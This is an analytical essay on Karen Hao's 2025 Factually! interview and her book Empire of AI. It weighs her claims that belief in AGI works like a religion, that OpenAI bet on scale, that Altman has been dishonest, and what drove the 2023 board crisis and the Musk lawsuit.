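# Karen Hao's 2025 interview with Adam Conover about Empire of AI

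## The episode, the book and the two speakers

On 28 May 2025 the comedian Adam Conover released an interview with the journalist Karen Hao on his weekly podcast, *Factually!*. Eight days earlier Penguin Press had published Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The interview runs for about 70 minutes. Podcast apps list it as *A.I. Companies Believe They're Making God with Karen Hao*, and the video circulated as *A.I. is a Religious Cult with Karen Hao*. Both have the same short description, which begins "Silicon Valley has started treating AI like a religion. Literally," and presents the interview as a conversation about what happens to everyone else "when tech bros with infinite money think they're inventing god."

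The show wrote the title and blurb to attract listeners, so they are weak evidence of what Hao thinks. In *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, a Scientific American interview about the book, she made the point more drily, saying that the AI industry has a "huge ideological component" and that the quest for a machine with general intelligence is at the center of it.

The show's listings include the recording and a description but no transcript, so this report relies on the book and other interviews for Hao's arguments, mainly interviews from the same few weeks. She spoke to the technology critic Ed Zitron on 14 May, for the Better Offline episode *Empires of AI With Karen Hao*, and to PBS, the American public broadcaster, on 8 June.

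### Conover and his AI guests

Conover became known for *Adam Ruins Everything*, a television series that debunked popular misconceptions and showed its citations on screen. He was not a neutral interviewer on AI, having served on the Writers Guild of America's negotiating committee during the 2023 screenwriters' strike, when limits on the studios' use of AI were among the union's main demands.

*Factually! with Adam Conover*, carried by the podcast network Headgum, is described in its listing as "an investigative comedy podcast." In practice Conover talks to one expert a week, often someone with a new book, for an hour or more. The guests on either side of Hao were the philosopher Kate Manne and the law professor Mary Ziegler. Between interviews Conover releases shorter monologues. The format gives guests time to lay out a long argument, but it seldom includes an opponent, so a listener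 who wants to know what OpenAI would say in reply has to look elsewhere.

AI was a regular subject on the feed, and the coverage was clearly critical overall. Between late February and the end of June 2025, the feed carried interviews with Zitron, titled "The AI Hoax is Destroying America," with the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill on face recognition, and with Hao. It also carried two monologues, one about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and one about AI making people dumber.

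Still, the show's AI guests disagree in ways that bear on Hao's case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that current methods have deep technical limits. Zitron's complaint is largely financial, and another of his episodes is titled *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor first appeared in *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, where they discussed, among other things, low-paid human labor that companies pass off as AI. They returned on 18 March 2026 for *Debunking AI’s “Existential Risk” with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* to discuss their essay "AI as Normal Technology," which offers an alternative to treating AI as a potential superintelligence. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, takes the dangers much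 more seriously. He discussed whether AI can ever really be safe in *An AI Safety Expert Explains the Dangers of AI with Steven Adler*.

Hao's argument doesn't require AI companies to run out of money, as people who think AI is a bubble expect, or their products to work, perhaps too well, as people who think AI is dangerous expect. A company can use up a great deal of land, water and cheap labor whether it meets all of its promises or falls well short of them.

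Hao had been on Conover's show before. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, she explained what had happened in *What the Hell Happened at OpenAI with Karen Hao*. According to the episode's description, they discussed the company's history, its trouble with being a nonprofit, and how AI's future depends on "the capitalist forces that drive it." The description doesn't mention religion, which was the headline of the interview eighteen months later. The book covers both capitalism and religion, and much of the difficulty in assessing Hao's case is working out how the two themes fit together.

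### Hao's reporting on OpenAI

Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015, according to her biography at the podcast Hidden Forces. She worked at a startup spun out of X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, before turning to journalism. She joined MIT Technology Review in 2018 and became its senior editor for AI.

In 2019 OpenAI let Hao spend three days in its San Francisco office. It was then a small research lab, three years away from releasing ChatGPT. It had started as a nonprofit that promised to share its work, but had just set up a profit-making arm and taken a billion dollars from Microsoft. Hao also did nearly three dozen interviews, and Technology Review published her profile of the company in February 2020. She reported "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses" and what it did in private. The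 Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted those words the same week.

The Next Web also ran its article under a line describing OpenAI's charter, the 2018 document that sets out its mission, as having taken on "a quasi-religious quality." The line fairly reflected Hao's profile, in which she described co-founder Greg Brockman reciting the charter over lunch as though it were scripture. Hao didn't come up with the religious comparison to sell her 2025 book, since it predates the podcast's title by more than five years and also predates nearly all of OpenAI's funding.

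Some readers thought the profile was unfair. It prompted a thread on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, one commenter wrote that Hao had found no weak points but had stabbed the company in the back anyway, and concluded "don't trust Karen Hao in the future." That is a complaint about loyalty, which a reporter doesn't owe. A more careful commenter observed that people also accuse DeepMind, IBM and the whole field of hype, so OpenAI was hardly special, but granted that the accusation might still be true. This second objection is reasonable and also applies to the book. If every large AI company behaves in roughly the same way, OpenAI's peculiar creed may explain less than a close study of OpenAI suggests.

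OpenAI didn't like the profile either. When Technology Review ran an extract from the book in May 2025, it called the profile "the story that enraged OpenAI" in the headline.

Hao moved to the Wall Street Journal in 2022, covering Chinese technology from Hong Kong, and left in 2023 to write for The Atlantic. She was already working on the book when OpenAI's board fired Altman, and within days she and Charlie Warzel used some of that work in an Atlantic article. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post named after the article, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, that it contained details he had seen nowhere else. He thought it strongly supported the theory that the firing resulted from a dispute between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who wanted to proceed carefully. Hao now co-hosts a BBC podcast, *The Interface*, and helped create a Pulitzer Center program that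 has trained thousands of journalists to cover AI.

### How she reported the book, and how people received it

*Empire of AI* is based on more than 300 interviews with around 260 people. Some summaries give the number of people as 300, but Big Think gives the lower figure of 260. More than 90 of those interviewed were current or former employees and executives of OpenAI, which had roughly 770 staff when its board fired Altman. Hao also had correspondence, internal documents and messages from Slack, the company's chat system. For the chapters on AI's harms, she went to Kenya and Colombia, among other places, and talked to people who do the industry's low-paid work.

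OpenAI declined to take part. Shortly before publication, Altman posted that several books about him and the company were coming out and that OpenAI had cooperated with only two, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He added that no book would get everything right, especially when some people were "so intent on twisting things." He didn't name Hao or dispute any particular fact, which makes the post hard to assess as criticism.

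The refusal still leaves a gap, because people who talk to a critical reporter without their employer's approval are not a random sample of the staff, and those who left unhappy have more reason to talk. The documents help, since a message written in 2021 can't be influenced by a grievance from 2023. Hagey's book *The Optimist* also helps, because it came out at almost the same time and covers much of the same ground with Altman's cooperation. Tim Wu, who reviewed both books for the New York Times, noted that they shared many of their sources and judged Hao's the broader, darker and more critical. The books disagree mostly about what events mean, and where they agree that something happened, a reader can be fairly confident that it did.

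Reviewers praised the book. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* called it "a jaw-dropping indictment." The book became a New York Times bestseller, and in 2026 it won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism. These honors reflect the quality of the reporting and writing, but they don't guarantee that every figure is correct. In December 2025, after readers had checked her figures, Hao corrected a comparison of water use that was off by a factor of a thousand.

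### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, though definitions differ. Introducing Hao on PBS, John Yang described it as a theoretical AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, unlike a program that only recognizes images or plays chess. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that did most office jobs well but failed at a puzzle children find easy would meet OpenAI's definition but not Yang's.

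Hao emphasizes this looseness. She told Scientific American that scientists have no agreed account of what intelligence is, and so AI and AGI are "inherently unmoored concepts." This weakens a company's claim that AGI is near, because the company gets to decide what qualifies as AGI. It weakens claims about particular abilities much less, because people can check whether a model can prove a theorem or fix a bug without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

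An AI model is a very large network of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training a model means running huge quantities of text or images through it and adjusting the numbers slightly each time its output is wrong. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Scaling means improving models mainly by using more compute, more data and larger networks. The alternative is to look for cleverer methods that need less of these. Developers can do both, but they have to divide their money between them.

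All that calculation happens in data centers, buildings full of computers that use electricity day and night and often water for cooling. Companies also pay data workers, frequently through contractors in poorer countries, to label, write, rate or filter the training material. The workers Hao interviewed in Kenya had graded graphic content by severity so that ChatGPT wouldn't reproduce it.

### How the parts of the argument connect

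Hao begins with the belief that AGI is coming and could end disease or end humanity. To people who believe this, it matters enormously who builds AGI first, and ordinary objections to what building it takes start to look petty. OpenAI under Altman also bet that scaling was the way to reach AGI. Together, the belief and the bet meant the company had to build bigger models, and build them before its rivals did. Bigger models need more text and images made by other people, more data workers, and more data centers with the land, power and water to run them. Hao compares the companies that gather all this to colonial empires, partly because of their size and partly because, as she sees it, the people who bear the burden have little say and get little back.

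The companies then use the belief to win consent for the next round. Hao told The Intercept (2026) that they have used the AGI narrative "to accrue more capital, land, energy, water, data," and that they have gathered more critical resources than almost anyone in history. She doesn't think any of this was inevitable, and she believes there is a clear way to get AI's benefits without giving up so much.

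Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others. A contractor in Nairobi can be underpaid whatever anyone in San Francisco believes about AGI, and Altman could be sincere about AGI and wrong about scaling, or insincere and right. The claim that belief drives the spending needs the most support, because competition and the prospect of profit might have produced much the same data centers without it. Big Think, introducing its interview with Hao, says that the founders' fear of AGI in the wrong hands may have been genuine, but that the mission has nonetheless functioned as "a marketing ploy." A belief can be both sincere and useful as marketing, so showing which of the two drives the spending would take further evidence.

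## The claim that belief in AGI works like a religion

Hao usually calls belief in AGI "quasi-religious." Her argument starts from the lack of any agreed scientific account of intelligence. Without one, nobody can set a test that would show a machine had matched people, and executives, she told the climate news outlet Drilled in October 2025, can describe the goal in whatever way suits their audience. Anyone who is sure that AGI is coming soon must therefore be relying on conviction. Conviction about something this big can justify spending almost any sum, keeping research secret and keeping control in a few hands.

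### Definitions of AGI

A company can define AGI without defining intelligence, as OpenAI did when it made "most economically valuable work" the test in its charter. Economists routinely measure work, so psychologists' disagreements about intelligence don't make this definition untestable. It is still loose, because "most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and the charter doesn't specify who decides when a system qualifies.

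OpenAI has used other definitions too. *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives one based on intelligence, calling AGI "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a financial standard reportedly used in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI is AI that can create $100 billion in profits. That standard depends on profits rather than intelligence, so a mediocre system that sold enough advertising might meet it. In Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, Hao repeated an old joke from inside OpenAI that if you ask 13 employees what AGI is, you'll get 15 definitions.

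Hao says Altman also changes his description of AGI to fit the audience. In her account, he tells Congress about a magic wand that will cure cancer and solve climate change, chief executives about an employee they can buy as a service, and ordinary customers about a friend or an assistant. She gave these summaries to Drilled without quoting particular speeches. By themselves they don't prove much, since someone selling electricity in 1900 could honestly have promised light to households and motors to factories.

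The descriptions of AGI become a problem when they conflict. In January 2025, Altman announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, beside President Trump and spoke of AGI getting built in America and of creating "hundreds of thousands of jobs." The clip appears in Democracy Now!'s May 2025 interview, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. Yet OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most paid work. Both could be true for a while, since data centers need builders, but the announcement addressed only the construction jobs.

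OpenAI's own documents support the last step in Hao's argument, from conviction to money and secrecy. In its 2018 charter, the company wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources," that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence on AGI's effects, and that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Altman (2026) was blunter in *Our principles*, conceding that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks weird and attributing the purchases to "our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity." This is close to Hao's thesis, although a chief executive's account of his motives isn't independent evidence of them.

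Altman's statement mentions AGI only twice and never defines it. The headline of heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the change since the charter as "Less AGI, more power question." Although there is no agreement yet that AGI exists, OpenAI still has a chief executive of AGI deployment, Fidji Simo, according to Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don't Apply. We're Not a Typical Company* (2026).

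### Fervor, ritual and a remark about founders

Hao used to assume that talk of utopia and extinction was just a tool for gaining power, but her interviews changed her mind. She told Better Offline that she met people whose voices quivered as they described their fear that the world might end.

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He said going inside would be optional. A researcher who was there told Hao that some people, including Sutskever, believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture." *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) also reports Sutskever's practical reason for the bunker, which was that governments would want the technology so badly that the people who made it would need protection. The word "rapture" was the researcher's,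 and it shows how Sutskever's group looked to someone who was apparently outside it.

The rituals are milder. Besides Brockman's recital of the charter, OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the document, a detail The Next Web highlighted from Hao's profile. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020) reports that staff also voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and half of them bet that it was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. The vote seems like weak evidence of a shared creed, because their estimates differed widely and it was mostly a fun way to bond.

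Hao quotes Altman's remark about religion at the start of the book. On Democracy Now! she recalled him concluding in 2013 that "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company." Altman puts it a little differently in his post, *Successful people*, which is only a few sentences long. He repeats a saying that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries and the most successful create religions. He credits it to Qi Lu, a technology executive, and adds that he doesn't know where it came from. He then says that the best founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion," and that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. He thinks this is mostly why big companies don't come from pivots, in which a startup drops one idea and tries another.

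The post isn't about AI, and it predates OpenAI by two years. Hao's book quotes it accurately, judging by the passage Johnson reproduces in *“Empire of AI” w/Karen Hao*. The post doesn't show that Altman planned a cult, but it does show that he already thought a quasi-religious purpose helps make companies big. Hao told Democracy Now! that he later made OpenAI a nonprofit with a compelling mission because he couldn't compete with Google on money and needed another way to recruit.

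### Boomers and doomers

Hao divides believers in AGI into boomers, who expect it to bring abundance, and doomers, who fear it will destroy humanity. At OpenAI, the two camps fought over how quickly to build and release models, which contributed to the 2023 board crisis. She has asked people in both camps to explain how the future they describe would come about, and she doesn't think they can.

One boomer told her that after AGI, "everything becomes perfect." She asked how AGI would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but he thought it could help the middle class, perhaps through cash payouts from the trillions of dollars it would create. Hao asked who would be making the payouts. It's a good question, but it damages the boomer's politics rather than his forecast, because someone can be right that machines will soon do most work and have no idea who will get the money.

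The doomers have more of an argument, as Hao describes it. They think human intelligence is a form of computation, so enough data and computing power will eventually reproduce it. People learn from each other through communication that is slow and full of misunderstandings, whereas they think digital minds could communicate perfectly and improve much faster. They also say that no species has ever ruled over a superior one. Some serious philosophers reject the computational view of the mind, and the point about species is a weak generalization. OpenAI's definition doesn't depend on the computational view, since a machine could do the accounts better than a person without thinking like one. All of the doomers' premises are open to dispute, but a critic who refuted one would give them a reason to change their minds.

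Hao also claims that both camps think AGI is possible and near, and so conclude that they should control it themselves. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that each company claims that it alone has the scientific and moral clarity to bring people to heaven and keep them out of hell. This describes the founders well. OpenAI presented itself as the good alternative to Google. Dario Amodei, whom Hao considers a sincere doomer, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which builds the same kind of model.

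It describes other doomers badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic doomers, want a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research, according to Arc. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent. Under a ban, nobody would control AGI, including them. People who think nobody should build AGI don't usually found companies to build it, so a reporter who studies those companies will mostly meet doomers who are willing to build it.

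OpenAI's charter included an exception, promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Altman's 2026 principles don't repeat the promise, which is a point in Hao's favor. He writes there that he wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible." Hao had described that position to Masters of Scale a year earlier, saying that OpenAI would deliver the technology to everyone but make sure they got it through OpenAI.

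### Sincerity, evidence and self-interest

Other writers have called the belief religious without the qualifier "quasi." When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* described belief in AI as a faith with "many popes." In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, cites an actual church. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered Way of the Future with the US tax authorities for the worship of an AI godhead. He closed it in 2021 and announced its revival in 2023 with, he said, a couple of thousand people. Epstein thinks technologists keep recycling religious themes because people developed those themes to cope with anxiety about death and the future.

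He may be right, but a belief's resemblance to religion doesn't show whether it is true. Americans who dug fallout shelters in 1961 also talked about the end of the world, and the nuclear weapons they feared existed. The comparison combines the claims that people sincerely believe in AGI, that they have no evidence for it, and that the belief benefits them. Any of these could be true without the others.

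What people say privately and what they give up are evidence of whether their beliefs are sincere. Hao has strong evidence that OpenAI's staff are sincere, and Aaronson's *Openness on OpenAI* supports it. He found the people he met there "dead serious" about getting AI right, though he acknowledged that he had mostly dealt with those focused on safety. Whether Altman is sincere is an open question. Hao told Better Offline that none of her interviewees, however closely they had worked with him, could fully explain what he believes.

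People can hold a belief fervently whether or not there is evidence for it. To show that a belief lacks evidence, a critic would need to find that no observation bears on it, or that believers ignore the observations that do. Hao told Democracy Now! that no scientific evidence shows AGI can be developed. But on Better Offline she said that believers of both kinds can now point to "an abundance of evidence," and that their beliefs have grown stronger as the models have progressed. She meant this as a warning about echo chambers, but it also implies that believers are responding to the models' progress.

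Hao's observations of converts are just as ambiguous. Some people who told her in 2019 that they didn't really believe in AGI fully believed in it by the time she interviewed them for the book. She attributes this to working among believers and to people's tendency to adopt beliefs that bring them power and wealth. She compares it to the novel *Dune*, in which people knowingly create a myth and then come to believe it themselves. But the converts had also spent those years watching language models get much better, and her interviews can't show whether that was what changed their minds.

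Hao has also cited a survey of experienced AI researchers without ties to the industry, telling Scientific American that about three quarters of them doubted the field was on the path to AGI. This is better evidence than quivering voices because it concerns the technology. But it fits poorly with the rest of her argument, since researchers need some idea of what AGI is to judge whether the field is on the path to it. The survey also dates from 2025, and models have since solved many of the benchmarks they failed then.

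The easiest claim to defend is that belief in AGI is useful to AI companies, which would be true even if the belief were correct. Talk of AGI makes a chatbot look like an early version of something that can do almost anything. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggesting that AI could solve the state's traffic and homelessness. It's much harder to show that people hold the belief because it is useful. If they did, the belief should be rare among people who have nothing to gain from it.

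### People who fear extinction and people who set dates

Belief in AGI isn't rare among AI researchers. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left a senior role at Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, has the same fear. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024 and urged his former colleagues in a parting message to "Learn to feel the AGI" (Fortune, 2024). In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*.

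Some of these people still have interests of their own. Leike went on to work for Anthropic, and warning about AI brings attention and sometimes donations. But resigning from a leading AI company means giving up a well-paid job, which makes it an unlikely way to promote the company's products. Their fear could still be mistaken, but their resignations are evidence against the idea that people believe in AGI mainly because it benefits them.

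Some believers also make forecasts that can be proved wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks a typical person can. In November 2026 he put the chance of one before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses a much stricter standard for AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that he expects AGI within two to three years.

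Hao could fairly reply that two founders of the same laboratory, both with a large stake in the answer, don't mean the same thing by AGI. That's true, and it's a reason to check which definition a forecaster is using before being impressed by the date. But a vague goal can have fairly precise stages, and each founder has described one that either will or won't happen. If AI systems still can't do what a typical person can when 2028 arrives, Legg's forecast will look bad.

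People can also doubt superintelligence without having a theory about those who believe in it. "AI as Normal Technology," the essay that brought Narayanan and Kapoor back to Factually!, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades, because businesses, laws and habits took time to adapt. They disagree with Legg and Hassabis about how fast the world will change.

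## How OpenAI came to bet on scale, and Altman's part in it

In Hao's account, OpenAI's leaders decided about a year and a half after founding the organization that the way to reach AGI was to build the biggest computer in history, and most of what she objects to in the company follows from that decision. A company can be sure that AGI is coming without choosing this route. Hao explained how OpenAI's leaders came to choose it on the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* in June 2025, two weeks after the *Factually!* interview. StationLM's *We All Suffer from OpenAI’s Pursuit of Scale* (2026) is a transcript of the podcast episode.

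### From a talent problem to a money problem

Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015. In Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, Hao said it began as a nonprofit largely because Musk disliked seeing Google, a for-profit company, dominate AI. The mission also helped OpenAI recruit people whom Google could pay more. Altman asked Sutskever if he wanted to do more than build products for a company. Sutskever left Google, and other researchers joined OpenAI to learn from him.

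Then the leaders decided to run existing techniques on far more data and far larger computers. Hao says three men wanted this for different reasons. Sutskever, a protégé of Hinton, held the computational view of intelligence, and his belief in how far scaling could go was extreme at the time. Most researchers thought the field needed new techniques. Altman had been president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, and had spent his career helping companies increase their user numbers and funding rounds by orders of magnitude. Brockman, who also came from startups, was enthusiastic too.

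Donations couldn't pay for computing at that scale. Musk, who had given $38 million according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), left in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled and which capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion and built the supercomputer. Microsoft would want a return, so OpenAI needed a product to sell, which gave it a reason to hide its methods from competitors. OpenAI's stated reason for secrecy was that publishing could help bad actors. Hao told Drilled that OpenAI's secrecy closed off the whole industry, because other labs saw that they could keep top researchers without letting them publish.

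Hao describes Altman as working out what OpenAI lacked in each period and then finding a way to get it. The nonprofit mission attracted talent, but the nonprofit form became an obstacle once the main shortage was money. She suspects that he was never strongly committed to it, though she calls this a guess. It is also possible that the founders meant what they said in 2015 and changed their minds when they saw how much money they needed. That explanation fits less well with what they said about openness, because early documents, some of which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show the founders accepting that it wouldn't stay open for very long.

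Some of OpenAI's commercial success was luck. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had about 200 testers for ChatGPT before its release and had to pay them to use it. A better model, GPT-4, had already finished training, and he saw ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the servers ready for it. Since then, compute and revenue have grown together. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, while revenue rose from $2 billion to over $20 billion. Friar thinks even more compute would have brought in customers faster. She may be right, but a company with more customers also has to buy more computers to serve them, and despite this revenue, Hao doubts OpenAI will ever make a profit.

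### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, an error measure that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. As long as the model was the right size for its compute and had enough text to learn from, the loss followed a smooth curve:

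L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and C₀ is a constant the researchers fitted to their results. Multiplying C by ten multiplies L by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which cuts the loss by about 11 percent. If the loss starts at 3, the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 5 percent. After the tenfold increase in compute, the loss is about 2.67 and the probability is about 7 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

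Those are steeply diminishing returns, but they are predictable, and it's easier to raise money for a bigger computer if you can say roughly what it will do. But the formula predicts only the loss. Nobody could tell from it whether a model with a loss of 2.67 could write a working program, let alone whether further scaling would lead to AGI.

Hao told Drilled that there is "no scientific basis" for choosing to scale, which is close to fair for 2017, when OpenAI made its choice. The formula came out after the company had created the for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's money, so it can't have been the reason for either. But from 2020 onward there was good evidence that bigger models would predict text better, and OpenAI had produced much of it.

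### Altman as a persuader

Hao thinks Altman's great talent is describing a future that people want to join and adjusting it to whoever is listening. She told *Tech Won't Save Us* that he has "a loose relationship with the truth." Some people who worked with him compared him to Steve Jobs and others called him a manipulative liar, and she noticed that their opinion depended on whether they liked where he was taking the company. So she stopped asking what they thought of him and asked what he had told them in a particular meeting about what OpenAI was doing and why. She had interviewed so many people from the company that she could compare answers from the same period, and she found that he was telling different people different things. Boomers and doomers each thought he was one of them.

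The method is clever because it relies less on anyone's opinion of Altman's character. But a vague speaker with hopeful listeners would produce the same result, so showing dishonesty requires specific statements that were false.

There is now some evidence of that kind. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. A month earlier the New Yorker had published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative,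 and Untrustworthy*. They wrote that memos compiled by staff including Sutskever and Dario Amodei added up to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations," quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

Sutskever, Amodei and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI, so they stand to gain from its embarrassment. But Sutskever and Amodei compiled their memos before founding those companies, and lying under oath is a crime. In Altman's favor, a law firm that investigated him for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal." According to Farrow and Marantz, the firm produced no written report, so it is hard to know how much weight to give that conclusion. Overall, Hao's portrait of Altman has held up well.

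### His removal and return in November 2023

On 16 November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors, Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted on a short video call to remove Altman. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that when they told him the next day, he asked how he could help and agreed to support an interim chief executive, but within hours he was fighting to come back. In public the board said little more than that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and 745 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, and apologized. By 22 November Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. The staff's loyalty was probably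 genuine, but a pending share sale that valued the company at $86 billion also gave many of them a financial reason to want him back.

Hao's Atlantic article that week had pointed to the dispute over how fast to commercialize. By 2025 she gave two causes. One was the clash between boomers and doomers, with the board leaning toward the doomers and the executive team toward the boomers. The other was that Altman made people uneasy when they couldn't tell where he stood. She argues that the two made each other worse. Many Silicon Valley founders bend the truth, but it matters more when their colleagues think the fate of humanity is at stake.

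Toner's explanation depends little on the ideology. In May 2024 she said that years of Altman's conduct had led the four directors to conclude that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us." According to Fortune (2024), she also said that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Emmett Shear, whom the board briefly made chief executive, also denied that it had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

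Brockman, who resigned in protest when the board fired Altman, told Stratechery that "interpersonal tensions" had built up because the leaders hadn't dealt with them in time. He may well believe this, but it's also the most comfortable explanation for someone who is still the company's president. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an extract from Keach Hagey's book, likewise describes conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances among insiders.

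The explanations overlap most in the details about safety reviews. According to Fortune (2025), Hao's book assigns much of the responsibility for the firing to Sutskever and Murati, who took their concerns about Altman to the board. The directors had already learned that Altman hadn't been open with them about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's procedures, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of Hao's 2025 Atlantic extract. Sutskever told three of them that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI." Sutskever's complaint was about honesty, but he cared so much because of his beliefs about AGI. He twice burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence at company retreats, according to Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*.

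So dishonesty looks like the direct cause, and belief in AGI seems to be why it was intolerable. Hao says roughly the same, though I put more weight on the dishonesty than she does.

 

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued in *OpenAI #12* that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what happened, and that they still botched the firing by failing to explain themselves in time. Hao is less sympathetic to the board. She told Analyse Asia that it was as undemocratic as the executives it opposed, since neither consulted the public, and that OpenAI was no better governed before the crisis than after it.

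### The restructuring and the trial

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about 26 percent of the shares, according to *OpenAI's for-profit conversion & the $1.4T-vs-$25B gap* (2026), an anonymous compilation by pq-cybarg.

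Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose with Microsoft's help. He wanted the for-profit structure undone and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lead lawyer responded with one word, "Appeal," according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. By then OpenAI, which investors had valued at $852 billion in March, was planning to sell shares to the public.

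The ruling was about a deadline and didn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding promise, so it gives little support to either Hao or Altman. The trial helps Hao's case mainly through the testimony it produced.

### Whether OpenAI had a choice

Brockman told Stratechery that he sees no other way OpenAI could have got to where it is. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, making a similar point about the verdict, that "purely nonprofit models are difficult to sustain at the cutting edge." Both are probably right if the cutting edge means the largest models. Hao objects that OpenAI helped define it that way.

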